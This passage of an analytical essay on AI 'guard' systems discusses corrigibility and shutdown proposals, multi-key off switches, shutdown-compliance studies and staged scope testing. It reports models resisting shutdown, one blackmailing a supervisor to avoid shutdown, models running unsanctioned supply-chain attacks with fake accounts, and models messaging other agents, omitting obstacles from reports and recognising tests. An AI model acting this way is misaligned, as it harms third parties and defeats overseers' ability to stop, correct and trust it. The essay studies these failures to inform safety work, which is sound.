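Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as these proposals assume. He compares Thornley's agent to his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant it has found but drops it when he asks. The order changes the dog's preference. Similarly, an AI that receives a stop order learns that a person thinks it is about to do harm, and an AI that cares about people's preferences will take that into account.

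*The Off-Switch Game* builds on this idea with an agent that knows its estimate of what is good may be wrong. Suppose a guard wants to isolate a site. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this does 10 points of good and a 30% chance that it does 20 points of harm. Acting without asking is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If the guard first waits for an overseer who knows whether the isolation would be harmful and stops it if so, the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The guard gains from leaving the overseer in control, so it needs no separate rule about obedience.

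The advantage of waiting shrinks as the guard becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the isolation is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, a difference of only 0.2. If an attacker controls the answer with probability f and always gives the more harmful one, waiting is worth 7 − 13f for the unsure guard and 9.9 − 10.1f for the confident one. The unsure guard therefore keeps waiting unless f is above about 46%, while the confident one stops waiting at about 2%. During an attack, a guard may well be confident about the site and suspicious of the messages it receives.

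A guard can care a great deal about people and still refuse a genuine order to stop, because it believes that an attacker sent it. Thorstad argues that an AI would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, to resist an emphatic order to stop before a catastrophe. That may be right for an assistant, but it leaves out this case.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In a new situation with many ways to carry on and one way to shut down, most of those goals would lead the agent to carry on. Thorstad calls the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection is convincing when new situations arise by chance, but less so for a guard, because attackers can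 search for the situations in which its training generalises worst.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi starts by proving that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent maximises one reward and earns nothing by shutting down. It can also tamper with its own reward, and the reward formula mistakenly gives some catastrophes a positive score.

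Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and doing the task. The impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything. The weights on these scores must differ enough that no success at the task can make up for disobedience.

For example, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and let the task be worth between −1 and 1. An agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so disobedience costs it 2 × 10 = 20 points. By Nayebi's formula, the truth, impact and task scores together can offset at most

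2 × 6 + 5 + 2 × 1 = 19.

Obedience scores higher by 1 point. If the developers double the value of preventing a catastrophe, so that the task score runs from −2 to 2, the total rises to 21 and obedience is no longer guaranteed to score higher. They have to decide the most the task could ever be worth and set the other weights to match, which is difficult when the task is preventing a catastrophe.

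Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game is always to propose an action and wait for approval. A guard could do this for its roughly 110 alarms a day, but not for an attack that lasts a few seconds. The game also has no impostors, so every approval comes from the real overseer.

A further theorem covers several rounds, agents that build other agents, and scores that the AI has learned imperfectly. It requires the penalty for disobeying now to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Under Nayebi's definitions, this is possible only if each round counts for less than an eleventh as much as the one before, so the guard would give little weight to future attacks. If each round counts for a twelfth as much, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure is about 22,600 times as high over five rounds as over one. The real risk may be far lower, but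 the theorem offers little assurance for a watch that lasts a year.

Attackers may also rewrite the guard. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and does something catastrophic only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

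Checking a limited number of steps is practical, and Nayebi shows that an inspector could do it without seeing the agent's private data. The principal could inspect the guard after every suspected break-in, although attackers who knew the length of the inspection could write changes that take effect later. The impossibility proof concerns all agents at once, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular simple guard is safe.

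### Making corrigibility the only goal

The alignment researcher Max Harms would remove the competing goal. His proposed AI has a single aim, to help its principal find and fix flaws in the AI itself. It sees itself as a tool that may be faulty, reports its reasoning honestly and takes actions that people can easily understand and undo. If its principal asks for coffee, it checks that the coffee won't burn anyone, then brings it because it was told to, not because it wants people to have coffee.

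Harms thinks it is easier to make an AI corrigible than to give it human values, for two reasons. Corrigibility is a simpler idea, so training is more likely to get close to it. If training falls slightly short, the error may also be correctable, because a mostly corrigible AI will let people make it more so, whereas an AI that wants paperclips and staples will protect both desires. Harms proposes starting with a fairly weak AI, looking for situations in which it resists correction, adding these to its training, and increasing its intelligence slowly.

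He hopes that such an AI could eventually help wise representatives of humanity build a defence against dangerous AI, and the design suits a guard. The guard would protect things only because the principal ordered it to, so it would have no reason to resist when the principal ended the order. It would also have a reason to keep thieves away from its switch, because a thief who disables or rewrites it takes away the principal's control. This is the only proposal in which the same goal leads the guard both to let the principal use the switch and to keep everyone else from using it.

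But that goal could also make the guard overprotective. It might screen the principal's visitors and messages for attackers and end up deciding whom the principal hears from. A goal that is almost the intended one could be worse. Harms gives the example of an AI that obeys wise adults but not less competent ones. A guard might similarly learn to obey its principal only when the principal seems calm and unpressured, and then refuse orders during an attack. People could correct this only if they noticed it before the attack.

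Harms sensibly advises against exposing the AI to the internet or to real enemies during training, but a guard trained this way would first meet its real opponents on the job. He also accepts that a purely corrigible AI would carry out a terrible order after checking that its principal meant it. Anyone who successfully posed as the principal could therefore direct the guard, which would be much more useful to an attacker than switching it off. Harms reports no experiments showing how often training would produce the kind of AI he describes.

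### Stopping what the guard has started

Switching off the guard doesn't necessarily stop work it has already set in motion, such as scans, a job scheduled for midnight or a request for an engineer to replace a router. In Arbital's example of a car-painting AI, the abort button also has to switch off the AI's microscopic machines. Nayebi's framework partly addresses this problem by requiring every agent that the first one builds to obey shutdown orders too, and by giving it the same five scores. That requirement doesn't cover the midnight job or the router, because neither is an agent.

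One solution is to give every program the guard starts a short-lived permit, which the guard renews while it is running. When the guard stops, the programs stop as their permits expire. If permits last ten minutes, an attacker can stop all the guard's work by cutting its connections for ten minutes, but if they last a day, a faulty scan can continue for a day after the principal presses the shutdown button.

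Stopping the guard and undoing its actions can have very different effects. Suppose it has isolated five sites, four of them malicious, when the principal finds a fault in it. An abort order that reverses everything would put the four malicious sites back online, while one that only halts the guard would leave the innocent site cut off. The principal therefore needs two orders, one to halt the guard without reversing anything and one to reverse chosen actions. Under the sample order, each isolation ends after 24 hours, so staff would have at most a day to review the five sites.

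An abort order also needs a limit on effort. A guard that has to make certain that everything has stopped can, like the broomstick, always find more to do, because there is always one more machine to check. The guard should keep a list of everything it starts, send each item one stop signal, report any that don't respond, and then stop itself.

### A switch with five keys

The proposals so far aim to shape the guard's goals. The developers can also put the off switch in separate hardware that follows a fixed rule, so that the guard doesn't decide whether to shut down or have to judge which orders are genuine. It must still not interfere with the hardware or the keyholders.

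Suppose five people each hold a key, leaving aside who should appoint them. For each person, there is a 5% chance that attackers control the key and a 10% chance that the person can't be reached when the principal needs a shutdown. All these events are independent. If the rule requires k keys, attackers succeed when they control at least k of them:

P(hostile shutdown) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 5.

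C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. A legitimate shutdown fails when fewer than k people are available, and the same kind of sum gives the probability of this failure.

| Keys required | Hostile shutdown | Legitimate shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With one key, the principal can almost always stop the guard, but attackers can also stop it nearly a quarter of the time. Increasing the number of keys to five leaves attackers almost no chance of stopping it, but the principal then fails two times in five.

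Requiring three keys is the best rule over a wide range of assumptions. If hostile and legitimate shutdown attempts are equally common, it has the lowest expected harm when a hostile shutdown is between about 0.4 and 65 times as harmful as a failed legitimate one. People who fear a catastrophe might put the ratio above 65 and require four keys, but they would then be unable to stop a faulty guard one time in twelve.

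Real keyholders are less independent than this. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw in the key software exposes all five keys, the chance of a hostile shutdown under the three-key rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Attackers may also make the keyholders they control refuse to take part in a legitimate shutdown, which raises the chance that it fails under the same rule from 0.86% to about 2.4%. A guard that had learned to avoid shutdown could also block a legitimate one by sending three keyholders reassuring reports.

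Different commands can require different numbers of keys. Two might be enough to pause the guard for an hour while staff take over, three to shut it down, and four to change its instructions, since an attacker who can change the instructions can do more harm than one who can only stop the guard. The rule would have to limit the number of pauses, or attackers with two keys could keep the guard paused by requesting a new pause every hour.

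### How often current models stop when told

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models obey shutdown requests. They inserted a shutdown request into records of AI agents working on programming tasks and asked a model to continue from that point. The model could stop, delay, refuse, or ask a separate program to check the request's digital signature, a code that only the real operator could have produced. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models.

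Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a second set, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on records of real developers' work. In an earlier round, Biyani and colleagues used the same requests without a signature check. In that round they also hid a stop request in files and other data that the agent read during its task, where the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

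| Model | Ignored a real request, no check | Ignored a real request, check available | Obeyed a hidden request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

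When the models had no way to check who was asking, those that obeyed real stop requests most reliably were mostly also the easiest to stop with a hidden one. The principal could switch off a guard built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but so could almost anyone who left a stop request in a file. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored all the hidden requests, but also nearly half of the real ones. Each model was tested on only 32 hidden requests, so a model that obeyed none of them might still obey several per cent of such requests in general.

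The signature check greatly improved most models' response to real requests. However, Biyani and colleagues didn't combine it with the hidden requests, and every completed check confirmed that the request was genuine. A guard's developers therefore can't learn from these results whether a model would check a forged order, see the check fail and keep working.

On the developers' records, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation of the signature. Some models explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 read that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, and took this as a reason to hurry. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was suspicion of the request, at 38.6% of failures, and few of the suspicious models used the signature check.

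Even a low rate of ignored stop orders matters if the guard runs for a long time. A guard that ignores 0.3% of stop orders and receives 50 a year has about a 14% chance of ignoring at least one each year.

How often models resist shutdown also depends heavily on how clearly people give the order. Thorstad reports a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above every other order, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply, or why people wanted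 the shutdown.

Thorstad takes this as weak evidence of a general danger, since most of the thirteen models caused little trenouble and no test involved serious harm. Still, a guard's principal should decide the exact form of a stop order in advance, state in writing that it overrides the task, and rehearse it.

These rates don't cover agents that prevent the shutdown order from being sent. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would look perfectly obedient in their tests. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down, and blackmailed him to make him cancel the plan.

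## Testing whether the guard stays within its task

A shutdown test covers one clause of the guard's order. Before a mistake can hurt anyone, the developers also need to know whether the guard keeps to its sites, its permitted actions and its limits on effort. They can test this in stages, giving the guard more contact with the real world each time it passes. The following plan is for the one-year guard over 10,000 sites.

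### Four stages

Testing starts in a toy world that the developers understand completely, such as a simulated network of 20 machines. Each scene comes in two versions that differ only in whether an attack is under way. If the guard isolates the same machine in both, it is reacting to something other than the attack. Passing shows that the guard lacks the crude faults of earlier examples, such as locking everything down or restoring the attack after collecting its reward. It shows little more, because a toy world, like SafeLife's boards, contains only the kinds of harm its makers thought to include.

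The main warning sign at this stage is resource use that grows with spare time. Suppose the guard has scanned all 20 machines and found nothing. If it then runs 20 more scans when it has one spare hour and 200 more when it has ten, its limit on effort isn't working. This matters because a year-long watch will give it far more spare time.

The next stage simulates incidents in a realistic network, with harmless decoys among the attackers. A decoy might be a hospital's backup program copying itself to a second machine, or a security firm breaking into a client's network with the client's consent. The testers also leave bait, such as a password for a server outside the register or a tool for starting new agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds such tests with Petri, which uses language models to simulate the whole environment. AISI's report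 *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one of these tests, in which no command reached a real machine.

Passing this test shows that the guard can tell threats from the kinds of lookalikes the testers imagined, and that it leaves the bait alone. Acting against a decoy is an obvious failure. Creating a helper agent without being asked is just as serious, even if the helper does useful work, because the principal's limits may not apply to it.

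In the third stage, the guard only gives advice. For three months, it reads the real logs of all 10,000 sites and records what it would do, while human staff take every action. At about 110 alarms a day, it makes roughly 10,000 recommendations. A pass shows that the guard's judgement is reliable on real traffic. Staff can check the alarms it raises, but a missed attack produces no recommendation to check, so the testers should plant simulated attacks in the logs and count how many the guard misses.

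Advice can still do harm if staff follow it without checking. The testers should therefore watch for repeated requests for more access and for reports that leave out awkward facts. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

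Last, the guard receives limited powers. It might isolate one site at a time for an hour, only if the owner has agreed and staff approve the action first. If that goes well, staff can review each isolation afterwards instead, and later raise the limit to five sites. A pass shows that, on real machines, the guard's actions have the effects it predicted. Testers should compare its choices with those from the advice stage. If it used to recommend a report but now isolates the site in similar cases, gaining power has changed its behaviour.

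OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar order. It announced that it would give the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and widen defensive use later. These stages limit who uses the system, whereas a guard's stages have to limit what the system itself may do.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the guard passes every trial. Let p be its true chance of failing in one trial, and assume the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

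(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The right-hand column applies each bound to a guard that makes 110 decisions a day, or about 40,000 a year.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.04 |

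The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but testers can't establish that from the record. The guard needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for nine in ten of its first alarms to be correct. To support that figure, testers would have to show the guard 30,000 decoys without a false alarm. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials if there are no failures, and about 4.7 million if there is one. If the developers then change the guard to fix the fault, testing has to start again because the new guard has no record.

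Running that many trials is unrealistic when each one is long. In a test AISI published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. Testers can check single decisions much more cheaply, but the worst failures may develop over many steps.

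OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. The model's system card reports flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, though roughly half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. If there had been no flags, the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour would have been about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

The formula also gives too low a bound for most real test programmes. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of 20 incidents, each repeated 50 times. If the guard always responds to the same incident in the same way, the testers have effectively run only 20 trials, and the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. Missed failures also raise the bound. If reviewers notice only half of them, 1,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of 0.6%.

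Even a perfect set of independent trials is evidence only about situations like the ones tested. A guard's job can differ from its tests if the guard gains new options or recognises when it is being tested.

### Options the guard did not have before

A weak guard can pass a test because it is unable to break the rule. As an AI becomes more capable, it gains options that nobody considered when writing its rules, a general problem that Arbital calls a context change. A list of things the AI must not disturb is especially vulnerable to this, because people are unlikely to list what the AI can't yet affect.

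AISI's December test, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), shows how much capability can change between models. The models had to gain control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. If AISI had told all three to stay out of the research systems, Sol would have had a perfect record even if it had tried to get in.

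The result shows why a scope test needs a control. Before testers credit the guard with leaving a server alone, they should order a copy of it to break into that server. If the copy can't, the fact that the guard left the server alone isn't evidence that it stays within its task. The result doesn't mean these models can break into any well-defended company, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections was off.

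A guard can also gain new options while its model stays the same. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured ability. A guard that passed its tests on a small budget therefore needs new tests before it gets a larger one. The same is true before adding a new tool or a second guard.

### The scope failures of 2026

Several tests and incidents in 2026 showed how AI systems treat the limits of a task. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it by asking it only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. AISI used Petri to simulate the whole scene and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which normally block attacks, to see what it would attempt without them. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the exercise.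 GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

AISI then tightened the instructions to allow only targets on a list of local systems. Complete attacks fell substantially, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports, but still happened occasionally. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra sometimes took this reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At other times it recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

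The guard's sample order requires it to contact the principal before disabling a system. Given these results, the order should also define approval as an explicit yes from a named person for that particular action. Silence or an automatic reply should count as a no.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, which show Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have misjudged which model was better at staying in scope.

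Internal tests led OpenAI to shelve its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

In July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's incident report. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK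 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, its standard practice at the time, and had disabled the usual safeguards.

The software company Hyrax (2026), in its account of AISI's report, says that some agents also left instructions for later runs in a shared code repository, and that one publicly offered to work with other agents on the challenge. Testers who counted only the programs an agent started would have missed these messages. A guard's testers should look for messages to other agents as well as for new helpers.

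Also in July, agents from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched its records for others, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found none as severe.

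### When an agent recognises a test

The mistaken instructions in Anthropic's four incidents gave Claude some reason to think that its targets were not real. AISI's later investigation shows that those instructions don't fully explain the attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

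The investigators edited the summary of earlier events that the model received to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The guard's correct interview answers about hospitals are therefore poor evidence of how it will act toward a hospital.

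Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the record and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they recognised the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because only better training would carry over to real work.

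An agent that recognises a test can distort the result by behaving better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks nobody real will suffer. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a guard, since an agent that wrongly decides a hospital is simulated can do real damage.

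Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found signs that Astra recognised an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Suppose a guard recognises the same share of 1,000 trials and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 589 trials then count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. But testers rarely know the true share, because an agent can recognise a test without writing anything about it. If it recognises every trial, a clean record gives no upper bound.

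Reading the agent's written reasoning helps less than it used to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

Hiding the test is difficult as well. AISI once put an open-source agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. A guard is easier to test covertly because its ordinary work is looking for attacks. Testers can plant harmless simulated attacks in the real logs throughout its service, so it can't easily tell a test from its job. However, a guard that knows about the planted attacks may mistake a real one for a drill.

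### How far this applies to a guard

These failure rates don't carry over to a purpose-built guard, which would have a defensive task and far fewer tools. The models were general-purpose systems given attack tasks, often in scenarios that gave them an incentive to overstep, and their usual safeguards were off. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the July attacks entirely unsurprising given the internet access and the disabled classifiers.

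But the disabled classifiers make the tests more relevant to a guard. A filter that blocks advanced cyber work would probably block part of the guard's job, so the guard's developers might have to loosen or remove the filter. Like the tested models, the guard would also have strong attack skills, a long unsupervised task and a clear measure of success. Mythos 5 turned to the real software project after its first attempts at the challenge failed. A guard that can't stop an attack by permitted means would be under the same pressure.

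The cases also support building the guard's limits into the network around it. Clearer instructions made Astra's attacks rarer, but telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not reduce its attacks. A guard with no route to unregistered machines can't reach them, whatever it concludes about them, provided the network works as its designers believe.

### Proof instead of trials

Trials test a few situations, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation in a model. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, set out Safeguarded AI, a research plan that would use such proofs to contain very powerful AI.

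People would first formally specify what it means to avoid a catastrophe, which is easier than specifying everything they value. Scientists would then build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. Inside a secure computing environment, a more powerful AI would search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a proof that the policy meets the specification in that model. A small, separately verified program would check the proof. Only a policy whose proof passed would leave the environment, and a timer would stop it after a fixed period.

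The proof would not claim that a catastrophe is impossible. It would give a limit ε on its probability for a policy π, covering every version M of the world that the model allows:

P(catastrophe | π, M) ≤ ε for every M.

Davidad caps the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that the guard doesn't keep increasing its effort without limit, as the broomstick did. A drastic plan could still reach the cap, so he adds a penalty for departing from a world in which no powerful AI acts. That world excludes both the attack and the guard, like the baseline that favoured quarantine in the earlier example. The model leaves human decisions largely uncertain to remove the guard's incentive to control people so that they match the baseline.

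One commenter doubted that anyone could check a model of the real world, because it would have too many states. The usual remedy is to merge similar states, which loses detail. Davidad replied that the resulting bounds can still be sound but may be too loose to justify using the policy, in which case the policy stays in its box. He did not expect existing checking methods to scale well and agreed that building the framework for the world model is the hard part. Another commenter asked how a specification could exclude an AI that drives people insane by persuasion. Davidad relied partly on the penalty and the uncertainty about human decisions, but conceded that someone could deliberately remove that uncertainty.

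The proof is only as good as the world model. Let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ ε + δ.

If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 1% chance of a serious error in the model, the overall limit is just over 1%. Estimating the chance of such an error, δ, means comparing the model with the world, which again requires trials and the 3/n bound.

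AISI's Zero Energy network provides a small example of such an error. A security company helped design the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Even so, a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A proof based on the intended design would have been valid, but the attack would still have worked. A guard's 10,000 sites would contain many such errors, and the sites' owners would keep introducing new ones.

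Davidad presented Safeguarded AI as a plan that might not be feasible, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later funded it as a research programme. The plan relies on effectively global limits on computing power to stop anyone else from deploying a dangerous AI first. Stopping such deployments is much of a guard's job, so the plan couldn't supply the world's first guard unless governments had already done part of that job.

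Proofs about small pieces of software need a much simpler model. Davidad cites HACMS, a project on provably secure software, as evidence that people can build an isolated computing environment that nobody can hack. With similar methods, a guard's developers could prove that the program controlling the isolation switches never cuts off more than five sites at once. They would still need trials to estimate how often the guard cuts off the wrong sites.

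## Deciding whether to deploy a guard, and on whose authority

Tests and proofs can lower the risk that the guard itself poses but never remove it. Someone with the authority to decide for everyone else therefore has to judge whether the world is safer with the guard or without it.

### Comparing two risks

Let a be the chance that the guard itself causes a catastrophe, either because it malfunctions or because its principal misuses it. Let r be the chance that someone else's AI causes one if nobody deploys the guard, and let e be the share of that risk the guard removes. All three refer to the same period, say ten years.

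Without the guard, the risk is r. With it, the world has to survive both the guard and the outside risk that remains, (1 − e)r. If the two are independent, the total is

a + (1 − a)(1 − e)r.

Deployment helps only if this total is below r. Collecting the terms that contain a gives

a × (1 − (1 − e)r) < er, or a < er/(1 − (1 − e)r).

If a guard halves the outside risk, e is 50%. In that case, a must be under 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, when r is 20%, and under about 1% when r is 2%. The table gives the limit on a for other cases.

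| Outside risk r | Guard removes 10% of it | Guard removes 50% | Guard removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 78% |

Much of the disagreement about guards comes from disagreement about r. Someone who puts r at 80% should accept a guard that has a 60% chance of ending in disaster if it halves the outside risk, but someone who puts r at 2% would consider the same guard far too dangerous. As r approaches 100%, the highest acceptable a does too. Yudkowsky, who puts r near 100%, has written that he would accept an AI able to perform a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

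Nobody can measure either number well. Showing that a is below 1% would take about 300 complete deployments without a catastrophe, by the 3/n rule from the testing stage, and the first failure could destroy everything, including the experiment. So the principal has to estimate a from tests of the guard's parts. A developer who is proud of its guard and afraid of its rivals will tend to estimate a too low and r too high, and both mistakes favour deployment.

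### Waiting, and other ways to lower the risk

A guard that beats doing nothing may still be a bad choice, because doing nothing is rarely the only alternative.

An alternative is to wait for more testing. Suppose the outside risk is 20% over ten years at a constant yearly rate, the guard would halve it, and a is 10%. Deploying now gives a total risk of 19%, barely below the 20% with no guard. If another year of testing would reduce a to 5%, waiting gives about 15.5%, even with the world unguarded for that year. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts a below about 8.9%.

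Another option is to lower r directly. Suppose an agreement between governments, together with better security at data centres, would cut r from 20% to 8%. Using only a guard with an a of 5% that halves the outside risk would give a total risk of 14.5%, which is better than doing nothing but worse than the agreement and added security. Adding the guard to those measures would raise the total risk slightly, from 8% to 8.8%, because its a of 5% would exceed the new limit of about 4.2%.

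The guard's supporters would answer that governments may never agree. If the chance of an agreement is only 30%, relying on it alone leaves an expected risk of 16.4%, and deploying the guard is again less risky. Keeping the guard ready and deploying it only if the talks fail looks better than either option, with an expected risk of about 12.6%. But that figure assumes that people can tell in time that the talks have failed, and that preparing the guard does not affect the talks.

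### Whether a Nanny is easier than full alignment

Whether to deploy a guard depends partly on how hard a safe one is to build. Goertzel recommended his Nanny because he thought it would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI, the name at the time for a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humanity however much it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers at the institute that later became MIRI, replied that a Nanny may be "FAI-complete", meaning that building a safe one would require solving most of the Friendly AI problem. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, a forum post about Goertzel's proposal, attributes much the same view to the institute.

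One commenter on that post thinks a Nanny could be harder to build than a Friendly AI, because its developers face all the usual problems and also have to state one particular wish correctly. Another approves of capping an AI's intelligence for a short time during testing, but points out that an AI that never modifies itself can still drift, because the world changes, and with it the meaning of the definitions the AI uses to interpret the world.

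The same commenter finds several flaws in the rule against actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. An AI can influence whether people object by how it presents a plan. It can pick a plan too complicated for them to follow, or divide an objectionable one into innocent-looking pieces. People might also come to trust the Nanny so much that they stop objecting to anything. The handover after 200 years is also a problem because a more intelligent successor is itself a threatening technology, and somebody would have to research and prototype it under a Nanny built to prevent such work.

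Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny is the harder project. He argued that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it redesigns itself is a thorny philosophical problem, and that solving it would reveal engineering problems nobody can foresee yet. A Nanny avoids this because it hardly redesigns itself. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* grants this point but thinks Goertzel is much too sure that he could design a working Nanny.

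Supporters have a reasonable case for a guard with a narrow task and strict limits. A commenter under Althaus's post goes too far in claiming that anyone who can program goals into an AI of this kind must be able to state all of human morality. The sample order for 10,000 sites doesn't mention morality, and it limits the damage by capping isolations at five. The objections apply almost fully to a Nanny that runs the world's robots for two centuries, and every extension of a guard's territory or term brings it closer to that case.

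### Weak guards in layers

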